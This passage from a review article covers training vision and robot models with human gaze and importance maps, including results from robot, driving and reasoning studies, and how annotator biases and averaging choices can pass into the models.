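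| Task | No gaze | Attention loss | Cross on the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack bowls | 38 | 60 | 72 |
| Stack cubes in order | 30 | 44 | 52 |
| Clear a table | 16 | 8 | 44 |
| Fold a towel | 42 | 20 | 44 |
| Put toilet paper on a spindle | 18 | 44 | 72 |
| Catch a rolling ball | 14 | 24 | 52 |
| Average | 26.3 | 33.3 | 56.0 |

The attention loss improved performance on four tasks and hurt it on two. The drop on the towel task is larger than chance would usually produce in 50 trials. Attention supervision therefore looks less consistently helpful than in *GazeAct*, where it helped on all 18 tasks. However, Zhou and colleagues kept the loss weight that Pani and Yang had chosen for predicted gaze, and results are very sensitive to that weight.

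The cross did much better, but it also supplies new information while the robot works. When Zhou and colleagues removed the cross from trials of the bowl task, success fell from 72% to 58%, still 20 points above the model without gaze. So more than half of the gain seems to have come from training with the cross, though 50 trials are too few to say exactly how much.

As a control on the ball task, they also put the cross at a random place, which gave 10% success, about the same as the 14% without a cross. A cross on the ball itself gave only 12%, although it was in the right place in 94.5% of the frames they checked. A cross where the ball was calculated to be about half a second later gave 38%, and predicted human gaze gave 52%.

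Almost a second before their arm began to move, operators in the demonstrations were already looking near the spot where the ball would arrive. Gaze was useful on this task because it marked a place that would soon matter, which an object outline or a HINT-style map of one photograph doesn't show. The result comes from a single task with a moving target, and the intervals for 38% and 52% overlap, so it is stronger evidence that looking ahead helps than that human gaze is better than a calculated path.

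### Why might attention supervision work here?

Selvaraju and colleagues found that supervising attention did not raise UpDn's accuracy on VQA-CP. The robot studies use essentially the same idea but report large gains. There is some evidence about why the results differ, but the explanation is still mostly conjecture.

Reich and Schultz had already shown that attention supervision can raise accuracy in VQA once the image features are correct and the maps mark the right boxes. The controls with uniform and central targets show that the placement of attention also matters for robots. At ten times its best weight, the loss in *GazeAct* would have looked as ineffective as attention supervision did in HINT's comparison, so an unsuitable weight could hide a real benefit.

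The toy model of the bananas suggests another reason. Moving attention to the green bananas left the answer unchanged only because $v$, the influence of the image, was tiny. With $v = 3$, the same move would change the answer from "yellow" to "green".

Training a robot may lead to a large $v$. The instruction to pick up a cup is identical in hundreds of demonstrations, but the cup's position varies. The robot therefore needs the image to copy the operator's movements, and $v$ must grow even without a gaze loss. Better attention can then change the action. In VQA, training puts less pressure on $v$ to grow because the language prior is enough to answer some questions.

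No one has tested this explanation. One test would be to leave the cup in the same place in most demonstrations. If the explanation is right, gaze supervision should help less as the instruction becomes a better guide to the movement.

Selvaraju and colleagues also supervised attention later in training, after the network had learned to answer questions, whereas the robot models receive gaze supervision while they learn their tasks. In Pani and Yang's simulation, the model with gaze was already 6 points ahead after a third of the training steps. That fits the idea that with gaze supervision a model doesn't have to discover where to attend, but confirming it would require a comparison with gaze supervision added only at the end.

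It is also unclear whether gaze training makes the robots' movements depend more on the places people looked at. Pani and Yang report that the ten patches with the most attention contained 51% of the predicted gaze after training, up from 19%, but the loss directly trains this agreement. A learned layer converts the whole instruction into the query used to compute attention, so part of the match could arise in that layer, as it could in the extra layers of Qiao and colleagues' network. Higher success rates show that the robots' behaviour changed. Covering the cup or the background in the camera image, before and after gaze training, would show whether it changed for the intended reason.

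### Maps made by a model

Recording gaze takes special equipment, and a vision-language model can often tell which objects matter. Gong, Bahrani and colleagues (2025), in *AutoFocus-IL*, replaced the human maps with automatic ones for robots and simulated cars:

1. Qwen2.5-VL, an open vision-language model, sees 25 frames from a demonstration, describes the task and lists objects that could appear.
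2. An object detector finds these objects in every frame and tracks them.
3. The model selects those that matter for the current action. For example, a pedestrian on the road matters to a driver, but one on the pavement usually doesn't.
4. A program puts a soft blob on each selected object and lets the blobs from earlier frames fade gradually.

The result is a map $g$ with values between 0 and 1. If $\psi$ stands for the activations in the last convolutional layer of the driving network, the extra loss is:

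$$\lambda \left\lVert (1-g) \odot \psi^2 \right\rVert_2$$

*GABRIL* (2025) introduced a loss that penalises activity outside the marked places, and used it with human gaze. A network can lower this loss without changing its behaviour by halving all the activations and doubling the weights that follow. HINT's ranking loss has a similar loophole.

In the driving simulator, plain imitation scored 47.8 on familiar routes and 12.2 on new ones, on a scale that combines success, safety and efficiency. AutoFocus-IL scored 62.4 and 30.2. It also beat six methods that use human gaze or saliency, by at least 2.2 points on familiar routes and 1.7 on new ones. Those margins are smaller than AutoFocus-IL's standard errors of 3.9 and 2.8, so the safer conclusion is that the automatic maps did as well as human ones.

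In a harder version, icons at the top of each frame showed the driver's previous action, which gave the network an obvious shortcut. AutoFocus-IL was again the best method, but its score on familiar routes fell to 44.7.

Without fading blobs, the average score over all four settings fell from 41.0 to 28.3, a much larger difference than the one between human and automatic maps. On a real robot arm, AutoFocus-IL succeeded in 28 of 40 trials, compared with 8 for plain imitation. These results suggest that the maps need not come from people, but Gong and colleagues don't report a run with random or misplaced maps, so it is unclear how accurate the maps must be.

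### Gaze as a guide to written reasoning

In *Learning Grounded Reasoning from Human Gaze*, Sarch, Campbell and colleagues (2026) use gaze to produce examples of written reasoning that give the image coordinates of the evidence at each step. They train a model to produce this kind of reasoning and don't train attention weights. They recorded the gaze of 58 people in 7,109 trials of answering questions about charts, counting objects and finding things in crowded pictures. They trained on 6,411 of the trials and held back the rest.

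For each trial, a large model (Qwen3.5 with 122 billion parameters) received the image, the question and a list of fixations, the places where the person's eyes rested. It wrote up to 25 candidate pieces of reasoning without seeing the correct answer. The researchers discarded those with wrong answers, contradictions or needless repetition, and fine-tuned a smaller model, Qwen3-VL 8B, on the rest. They then trained the smaller model with reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers and proper format but not resemblance to human gaze.

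They compared six kinds of training data:

- **No gaze:** the large model reasons from the image and question alone.
- **Raw gaze:** the fixation coordinates in order, mixed with what the person said aloud during the trial. The large model writes nothing.
- **Every fixation:** the large model must write a reasoning step for each one.
- **Shuffled:** the same as "every fixation", but with fixations from a different trial.
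- **Subset:** the large model chooses which fixations to use and can't add other places.
- **Loose guide:** the large model may ignore fixations and add places of its own. Sarch and colleagues call the resulting model the Gaze-Guided Reasoner.

To measure agreement with people, they put a soft bump around each point in the model's reasoning and a low, even background everywhere else. This gives a density $q$ over the image. If $u$ is the density of an even spread and $h_1, \dots, h_N$ are a person's fixations, agreement is:

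$$A = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{j=1}^{N} \log_2 \frac{q(h_j)}{u}$$

A score of 0 is no better than an even spread, and a score of 1 means the density at the fixations is typically twice that of an even spread. People's fixations, split into two halves, score 1.97. Accuracy in the table is a percentage averaged over six benchmarks.

| Training data | Accuracy before reinforcement learning | Agreement | Accuracy after | Agreement |
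|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 55.5 | 0.46 | – | – |
| No gaze | 64.2 | 0.71 | 68.8 | 0.99 |
| Raw gaze | 50.2 | 0.96 | 63.3 | 1.02 |
| Every fixation | 55.9 | 1.04 | 65.3 | 1.03 |
| Shuffled | 55.8 | 0.01 | – | – |
| Subset | 62.8 | 0.82 | 67.3 | 0.99 |
| Loose guide | 65.3 | 0.84 | 68.8 | 1.15 |

When the model had a step for every fixation, real and shuffled gaze gave the same accuracy, as they had with HINT. Real gaze produced the closest agreement with people, while shuffled gaze produced none. Unlike with HINT, neither helped. Accuracy barely differed from the original model's and was eight points lower than with training without gaze. People look at some places several times to refresh their memory, and a model that explains every glance learns to re-examine things in long loops.

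The loose guide did better, and Sarch and colleagues also ran a shuffled control for it. Before reinforcement learning, accuracy was 65.3% with the correct gaze, 64.2% with no gaze and 63.4% with shuffled gaze. Shuffled gaze lowered accuracy only slightly, probably because they had instructed the large model to trust the image when it disagreed with the gaze. This is the most direct evidence in any of these studies that the content of human gaze can raise accuracy, but the benefit is only one or two points. The large model's reasoning without gaze accounted for 8.7 of the 9.8 points gained over the original model.

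Even those one or two points are uncertain, because the published errors of about 0.2 points come from testing each model three times, not from retraining it. For two other small models, the loose guide again gave the best results of the gaze conditions, followed by the subset and then every fixation, but the published results for those models include no run without gaze. The freedom to ignore fixations also wasn't the only difference between the gaze conditions, since the large model wrote the loosely guided reasoning in one stage but used three stages for the subset and for every fixation.

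After reinforcement learning, the model trained with the loose guide and the model trained without gaze were equally accurate overall, though the gaze-trained model was slightly better at visual search and the other at counting. The gaze-trained model's agreement with people had risen further, from 0.84 to 1.15, even though it was not rewarded for this. The rise is probably a lasting effect of the gaze training, but there was no shuffled run at this stage to rule out other explanations.

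Sarch and colleagues also compared the models' reasoning. For each of 1,500 questions, they had GPT-6.1 Sol check one point and the claim attached to it. It rated the claim right and the point on or near its target in 74.9% of cases for the model trained with gaze and 70.5% for the model trained without it. Two people who checked a sample agreed with about 85% of these verdicts. The gaze-trained model more often divided a task into steps, while the other more often settled on an answer and then checked it.

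So human gaze made the written evidence more accurate and more human-like, but made no difference to the final answers. Sarch and colleagues show a few examples in which the model's internal attention is close to the coordinates it is writing. They don't report testing whether the answers depend on the written evidence by hiding the cited places and checking whether the answer changes.

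## How annotators' biases enter the model

The recording equipment, the choice of annotators, the instructions and the way researchers combine several people's maps can all distort a human importance map, and training may pass the distortion on to the model. Some methods are more sensitive to this than others. HINT reached the same overall accuracy on VQA-CP with inverted maps as with human ones, so a bias in the human maps can't have mattered much for that score. VisFIS lost accuracy when the maps were random, so a systematic error in the maps could probably lower its accuracy too.

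### The recording method

People look near the middle of almost any picture, and networks can learn this habit from human data. *Human versus Computer Vision* (Sirotkina, 2026) compared six programs that predict where people will look. Four are networks trained on recordings of human attention, and their maps depended mainly on distance from the centre. The other two compute contrast from the pixels alone, and their maps depended on local differences in brightness.

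Sirotkina then tested the networks on news photographs that 2,993 US adults had viewed at home while a webcam recorded their gaze. A map that marks the centre of every photograph had an AUROC of 0.715, higher than the best network's 0.692. A second version of the score corrects for people's shared habit of looking at the centre by using places where they looked in other photographs for comparison. By that score, the centre map fell to 0.502, about chance, and the four networks reached 0.534 to 0.543. Most of the networks' apparent agreement with people therefore did not depend on the particular photograph.

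In HINT, centre bias would raise the human scores of boxes in the middle of a picture. Over many pictures, the network could learn to prefer central boxes even when the question is about a sign at the edge. Dividing each map by the average of all maps reduces this problem, but it also lowers the scores of central objects that matter. Maps made with a mouse have another flaw, because the VQA-HAT workers could sharpen more of a photograph than the answer required.

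Webcams can collect gaze data cheaply, but they don't record everyone equally well. Brandl, Eberle and colleagues (2024) tested them on text in *Evaluating Webcam-based Gaze Data as an Alternative for Human Rationale Annotations*. Participants searched a paragraph in English, Spanish or German for the answer to a question. The time they spent on each word distinguished the answer from the other words with an AUROC of about 0.6 in English and Spanish and 0.7 in German, so gaze was a rather noisy guide to the words that annotators had marked.

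Webcam gaze was more useful for comparing explanation methods. Brandl and colleagues ranked five methods by their agreement with gaze and again by their agreement with the words people marked by hand. The two rankings correlated significantly in 9 of 12 combinations of model and language. They conclude that webcam gaze can't yet fully replace good hand-marked data but is useful where nobody can collect such data.

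In a side experiment, ten people used the same laptop under the same lighting. The webcam's accuracy averaged 54% for the six without glasses and 20% for the four with them. The sample is very small, but reflections from lenses are a known problem. The researchers also tried discarding recordings with an accuracy below 20%. Such a rule would remove many people who wear glasses, who tend to be older, so it could change whose attention the model learns from.

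### Differences between people

The most detailed evidence on demographic differences concerns text, not images. *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?* (Thorn Jakobsen, Cabello and Søgaard, 2023) analysed annotations by 744 people, split equally into six groups by age (under 36 or over 37) and ethnicity (Black, Latino or White). Each person labelled about ten texts, either judging whether a review was positive or answering a common-sense question, and highlighted the words that justified the label.

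The researchers compared highlights only on texts that all six groups had given the same label, but the groups still highlighted different words. On the reviews, young Black annotators agreed least with the others.

They then computed which words most influenced each answer from 16 language models that had trained on labels but not on highlights. On the reviews, these words generally matched the highlights of older annotators better than those of younger ones in the same ethnic group. Young White annotators were an exception on film reviews. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average overlap was 0.29, and the gap between the best- and worst-matched groups averaged 0.054. There were no large differences between groups on the common-sense questions.

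A model could match a group's labels without matching its highlights, so ordinary accuracy figures wouldn't reveal the mismatch. Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues expect models to be less robust for groups whose reasons differ from the models', but did not test this. Each group also supplied only one annotation per text, so some of the disagreement reflects differences between individuals rather than groups.

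For images, Sirotkina found that groups look at much the same places. A map built from a group's own gaze predicted where that group looked only marginally better than a map from a mixed group of the same size. The groups differed more in how long they looked. Museum visitors over 75 spent 23% longer on each place than those aged 19 to 34, and made 17% fewer stops. Webcam viewers also differed by age, race and political position, but these differences are less certain because the webcam timings run from the start of one stop to the start of the next, so they include the time between stops. When Sirotkina timed only the stops, the differences by age and race fell below 2% and reversed.

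For HINT-style training, differences in how fast people look around an image should matter less than differences in where they look, because researchers can give every person's map the same total weight. Where people look can vary with age. Children aged 3 to 6 spent 6.4% of their viewing time on text in a scene, while young adults spent 21.6%, presumably because most of the children couldn't read.

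*Detecting and Reducing Bias in a High Stakes Domain* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2019) studied a program that looks for aggression in posts by gang-involved young people in Chicago. Outsiders often mistake harmless posts for threats because the language is so local, so the researchers asked domain experts to mark the words that showed aggression. Even the experts changed their minds about some posts, and came to regard 39 of the 329 labelled as aggressive (12%) as controversial. If a label is wrong, a map of the evidence for it teaches the model to rely on the wrong evidence as well as to give the wrong answer.

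### Instructions that decide what counts

Zhong and colleagues asked the experts to mark the smallest set of words that mattered and to leave out words such as "on". This rule was useful because an earlier program had relied heavily on "a" and "on" in at least 10% of its aggression predictions. The researchers trained a network's attention to match the marked words, then inserted "on" into 800 posts. On average, the insertion changed the prediction from non-aggressive to aggressive for 23 posts, compared with 40 for the same kind of network trained without the marks.

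Part of that improvement came from the instruction, which had ruled out the words that caused the problem. The instruction also lost information, because only 274 of the 329 posts contained any words to mark. In the rest, the aggression was clear only from context, such as earlier posts or a dispute between two users. A network trained to find evidence in individual words can't learn those cases from the marks.

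Annotators don't always respond to instructions as intended. Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues asked annotators to mark all the supporting words in reviews, but in common-sense questions to mark only words whose removal would make them less confident. They meant the stricter instruction to shorten the highlights, but annotators marked 33% of the words in the questions, slightly more than in the reviews, possibly because the questions were harder.

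Whether annotators choose their own answer also matters. Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues let them choose, because explaining someone else's decision is error-prone. In VQA-HAT, workers received the correct answer before they marked the image. If that answer is based on a stereotype, workers have to find something in the picture that seems to support it.

### Averaging and the doctor example

Suppose researchers show annotators a photograph of a doctor and ask them to mark the regions that matter for deciding whether the person is a doctor. 80% mark the face and 20% mark the stethoscope. It is hard to tell someone's profession from their face, so most of the annotators may be relying on assumptions about doctors' age or sex.

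Let the map have 100 cells, with separate boxes of 10 cells for the face and the stethoscope. Each annotator gives every cell in the chosen box a value of 1, and the researchers average the maps. HINT's formula gives these scores:

| Box | Average inside | Average outside | Human score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.97 |
| Stethoscope | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.69 |

Suppose a network has an importance of 0.9 for the stethoscope and 0.2 for the face. This order is the reverse of the one in the averaged map, so the ranking loss is 0.7, and training raises the importance of the face and lowers that of the stethoscope. If the two importances were swapped, the loss would be zero. HINT would train the network in the same way if 51% of annotators had marked the face and 49% the stethoscope, because it uses only the order of the regions in the averaged map.

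Other methods treat the minority differently. In Self-Critical Reasoning, both boxes would be among the six most relevant, so its influence loss would not penalize a network for relying on the stethoscope. A loss that matches attention to the averaged map would train the network to put 80% of its attention on the face and 20% on the stethoscope. VisFIS counts a box as important if its score is above 0.55, so its sufficiency objective would leave both boxes visible. But if fewer than about 12% of annotators had marked the stethoscope, VisFIS would hide that box and train the network to answer "doctor" from the face.

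A real classifier has made a similar mistake without any human maps. In their work on Grad-CAM, Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses in pictures from a search engine. Its heat maps covered faces and hairstyles, and it mistook some doctors for nurses. A second network, which they trained on a more balanced set of pictures, did well on a balanced test, and its heat maps covered white coats and stethoscopes. Training the first network on the averaged map in the example would have reinforced its mistake.

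### Human maps used to reduce bias

Human annotation can also steer a model away from a stereotype. Burns, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Women also Snowboard*, did this for captions, where networks often wrote "man" or "woman" on the basis of the surroundings. Their method, Equalizer, uses the outlines of people in COCO. It covers the person to produce an altered image $I'$ and adds this loss wherever the correct caption says "man" or "woman":

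$$\big|\,p(\text{woman} \mid I') - p(\text{man} \mid I')\,\big|$$

The loss is zero when the network gives "man" and "woman" equal probability, as it should when the person is hidden. Another term uses the original image and is small when the correct word is much more probable than the other. For a picture of a woman it is roughly $p(\text{man})/p(\text{woman})$, so it doesn't penalize the network for writing "person". Both terms are computed from the network's output, so they don't depend on an explanation method.

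The table shows how often captions used the right gender, the wrong one or no gendered word, in per cent:

| Training | Women: right | Wrong | None | Men: right | Wrong | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 46.3 | 34.1 | 19.6 | 75.1 | 4.2 | 20.7 |
| Equal numbers of men and women | 47.7 | 33.8 | 18.5 | 75.9 | 4.4 | 19.7 |
| Equalizer | 57.4 | 13.0 | 29.6 | 59.0 | 4.6 | 36.4 |

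Equalizer misgendered women much less often. Balancing the training pictures hardly helped, unlike with the doctors and nurses, perhaps because women still appeared more often with particular objects. But Equalizer also used more neutral wording, and its caption quality fell slightly, from 25.2 to 24.3 on METEOR, which compares captions with human ones. When Burns and colleagues covered the people in the test pictures, Equalizer still wrote "man" about twice as often as "woman". When it was trained without the loss on covered images, the ratio was 3.45.

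Burns and colleagues decided to count everything inside a person's outline as legitimate evidence. They point out that this includes clothing such as dresses, and that using clothing as evidence may be inappropriate for some uses.

Equalizer also had the side effect of making captions more gender-stereotyped, by one measure. *Quantifying Societal Bias Amplification in Image Captioning* (2022) removed the gendered words from captions, trained a classifier to guess the person's gender from what was left, and measured how much easier this was with a network's captions than with human ones. Compared with its baseline, Equalizer reduced gender errors from 12.9% to 7.7% but raised this measure of stereotyping from 7.2 to 11.8. The paper suggests that once Equalizer has predicted a gender, it tends to add words associated with that gender, even for things that aren't in the picture. A similar measure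 for skin tone didn't rise.

In *Aligning Eyes between Humans and Deep Neural Network through Interactive Attention Alignment*, Gao, Sun and colleagues (2022) trained a classifier to label people in COCO photographs as men or women. One annotator reviewed 750 of its heat maps and corrected them by hand where the classifier's answer was wrong or the map included things like a motorcycle or a tennis racket. The researchers then fine-tuned the network to match the 295 corrected maps.

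Three other people judged the heat maps on 750 new photographs, and the share they found reasonable rose from 45.2% to 81.6%. Accuracy rose from 82.1% to 82.9%, which is not significant. Gao and colleagues don't report accuracy separately for men and women, or any test of whether the answers still depended on the rackets and motorcycles. Their results therefore don't show whether the classifier became fairer, although its explanations became more plausible.

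The remaining errors also became harder to spot. Before the correction, 33 of the 134 wrong answers came with a reasonable heat map, compared with 94 of 128 afterwards. Strout, Zhang and Mooney (2019), in *Do Human Rationales Improve Machine Explanations?*, noticed something similar with film reviews, though they had too few examples to be sure. When two text classifiers made the same mistake, the one trained on human highlights tended to pick sentences that supported the wrong answer, while the other more often picked sentences that contradicted it.

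### A risk that nobody has measured

No study seems to have trained a vision model on biased human maps and measured whether it then made more errors for particular groups of people. The risk follows from how the training works, as the doctor example shows, but its size is unknown.

The existing evidence is indirect. Sztukiewicz, Stępka and colleagues (2025) found in *Investigating the Relationship Between Debiasing and Artifact Removal using Saliency Maps* that successful methods for reducing bias move a vision model's focus away from protected attributes. This makes it plausible, but doesn't establish, that moving the focus towards such attributes would increase bias. Sirotkina's finding that groups look at similar places is mildly reassuring, although people glancing at news photographs aren't choosing evidence for an answer. The four out of five people who mark the doctor's face might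 also come equally from every group, so comparing groups of annotators might reveal nothing.

To test this directly, researchers could train the same classifier separately on maps that favour the face, maps that favour the stethoscope and shuffled maps, then compare errors for male and female doctors and nurses. Covering the face or the stethoscope in the test pictures would show whether the classifier depends on that region.

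### Safeguards and what they cost

Keeping each annotator's map separate preserves the minority's judgement. Let $d$ be the stethoscope's importance minus the face's. If each training step uses one annotator's map at random, the average ranking loss in the doctor example is:

$$0.8\max(d, 0) + 0.2\max(-d, 0)$$

The network that relies on the stethoscope now has a loss of 0.56 instead of 0.7, and the one that relies on the face has a loss of 0.14 instead of zero. The loss is lowest when both boxes are equally important to the network. This keeps the network from permanently ranking the stethoscope below the face, but it doesn't make the network rank the stethoscope higher.

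Collecting separate maps from each group takes many annotations. Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues needed 7,458 for 1,243 short texts, and one map from each of their six groups for every VQA-HAT training question would mean about 350,000 maps. Collecting maps by group also requires sensitive personal data. Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues excluded 185 of their 929 recruits, many because the ethnicity they reported didn't match the recruitment platform's records.

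Researchers can also keep some annotators' maps out of training and compare the model's explanations only with those maps. A model that has only learned one person's habits should then score worse. This leaves fewer maps for training, and it can't detect a bias that all the annotators share. Gao and colleagues used separate judges, who took about five days each, but all of them first watched a video explaining which heat maps count as reasonable. New people given the same instructions will tend to repeat any bias in those instructions.

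Accuracy by group measures the harm most directly. In the captioning experiment, ordinary fine-tuning had an error rate of 12.8% overall but 34.1% for women. However, this measure requires labels for the people in the test pictures, and categories such as race or binary gender are disputed. Results for small groups are also imprecise. With 100 pictures and 80% accuracy, the margin of error is about eight percentage points either way. Fewer errors in the gendered word can also come with more stereotyping in the rest of the caption, as happened with Equalizer.

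Inspecting heat maps is not a reliable way to measure a model's bias. *Investigating Bias in Image Classification using Model Explanations* (2020) treated heat maps focused on faces as a sign that a doctor–nurse classifier was biased, and those focused on clothing or stethoscopes as a sign that it was not. Because the explanations were imperfect, this approach could greatly overestimate the bias of an unbiased model.

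Another option is to have annotators mark only what is irrelevant, as Ross and colleagues did. In the doctor example, most people would probably agree that the wall in the background is irrelevant, and the network could still use the stethoscope. But it could also still use the face unless someone had foreseen that problem and marked the face too. What counts as irrelevant also depends on the task. Gao and colleagues mention a medal winner whose expression is neutral, so the background is the best clue to their emotion.

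Giving the maps less weight in training limits both the damage from bad maps and the benefit from good ones, and no weight is generally safe. In an experiment with ten training pictures per class, Gao and colleagues found that the weight made little difference as long as it wasn't zero, but in the robot studies a weight ten times too large removed the benefit of gaze.

A more selective approach would give less weight to pairs of boxes on which people disagree. Multiplying each pair's loss by the difference in human scores would cut the doctor example's loss from 0.7 to about 0.2, while a pair with a clear preference, such as the face over an unmarked wall, would keep nearly all its weight. But researchers need several maps per picture to know where people disagree. *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (2022) recommends asking for detailed annotations only where labels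 aren't enough, which could free part of the budget to have more than one person annotate the same picture.
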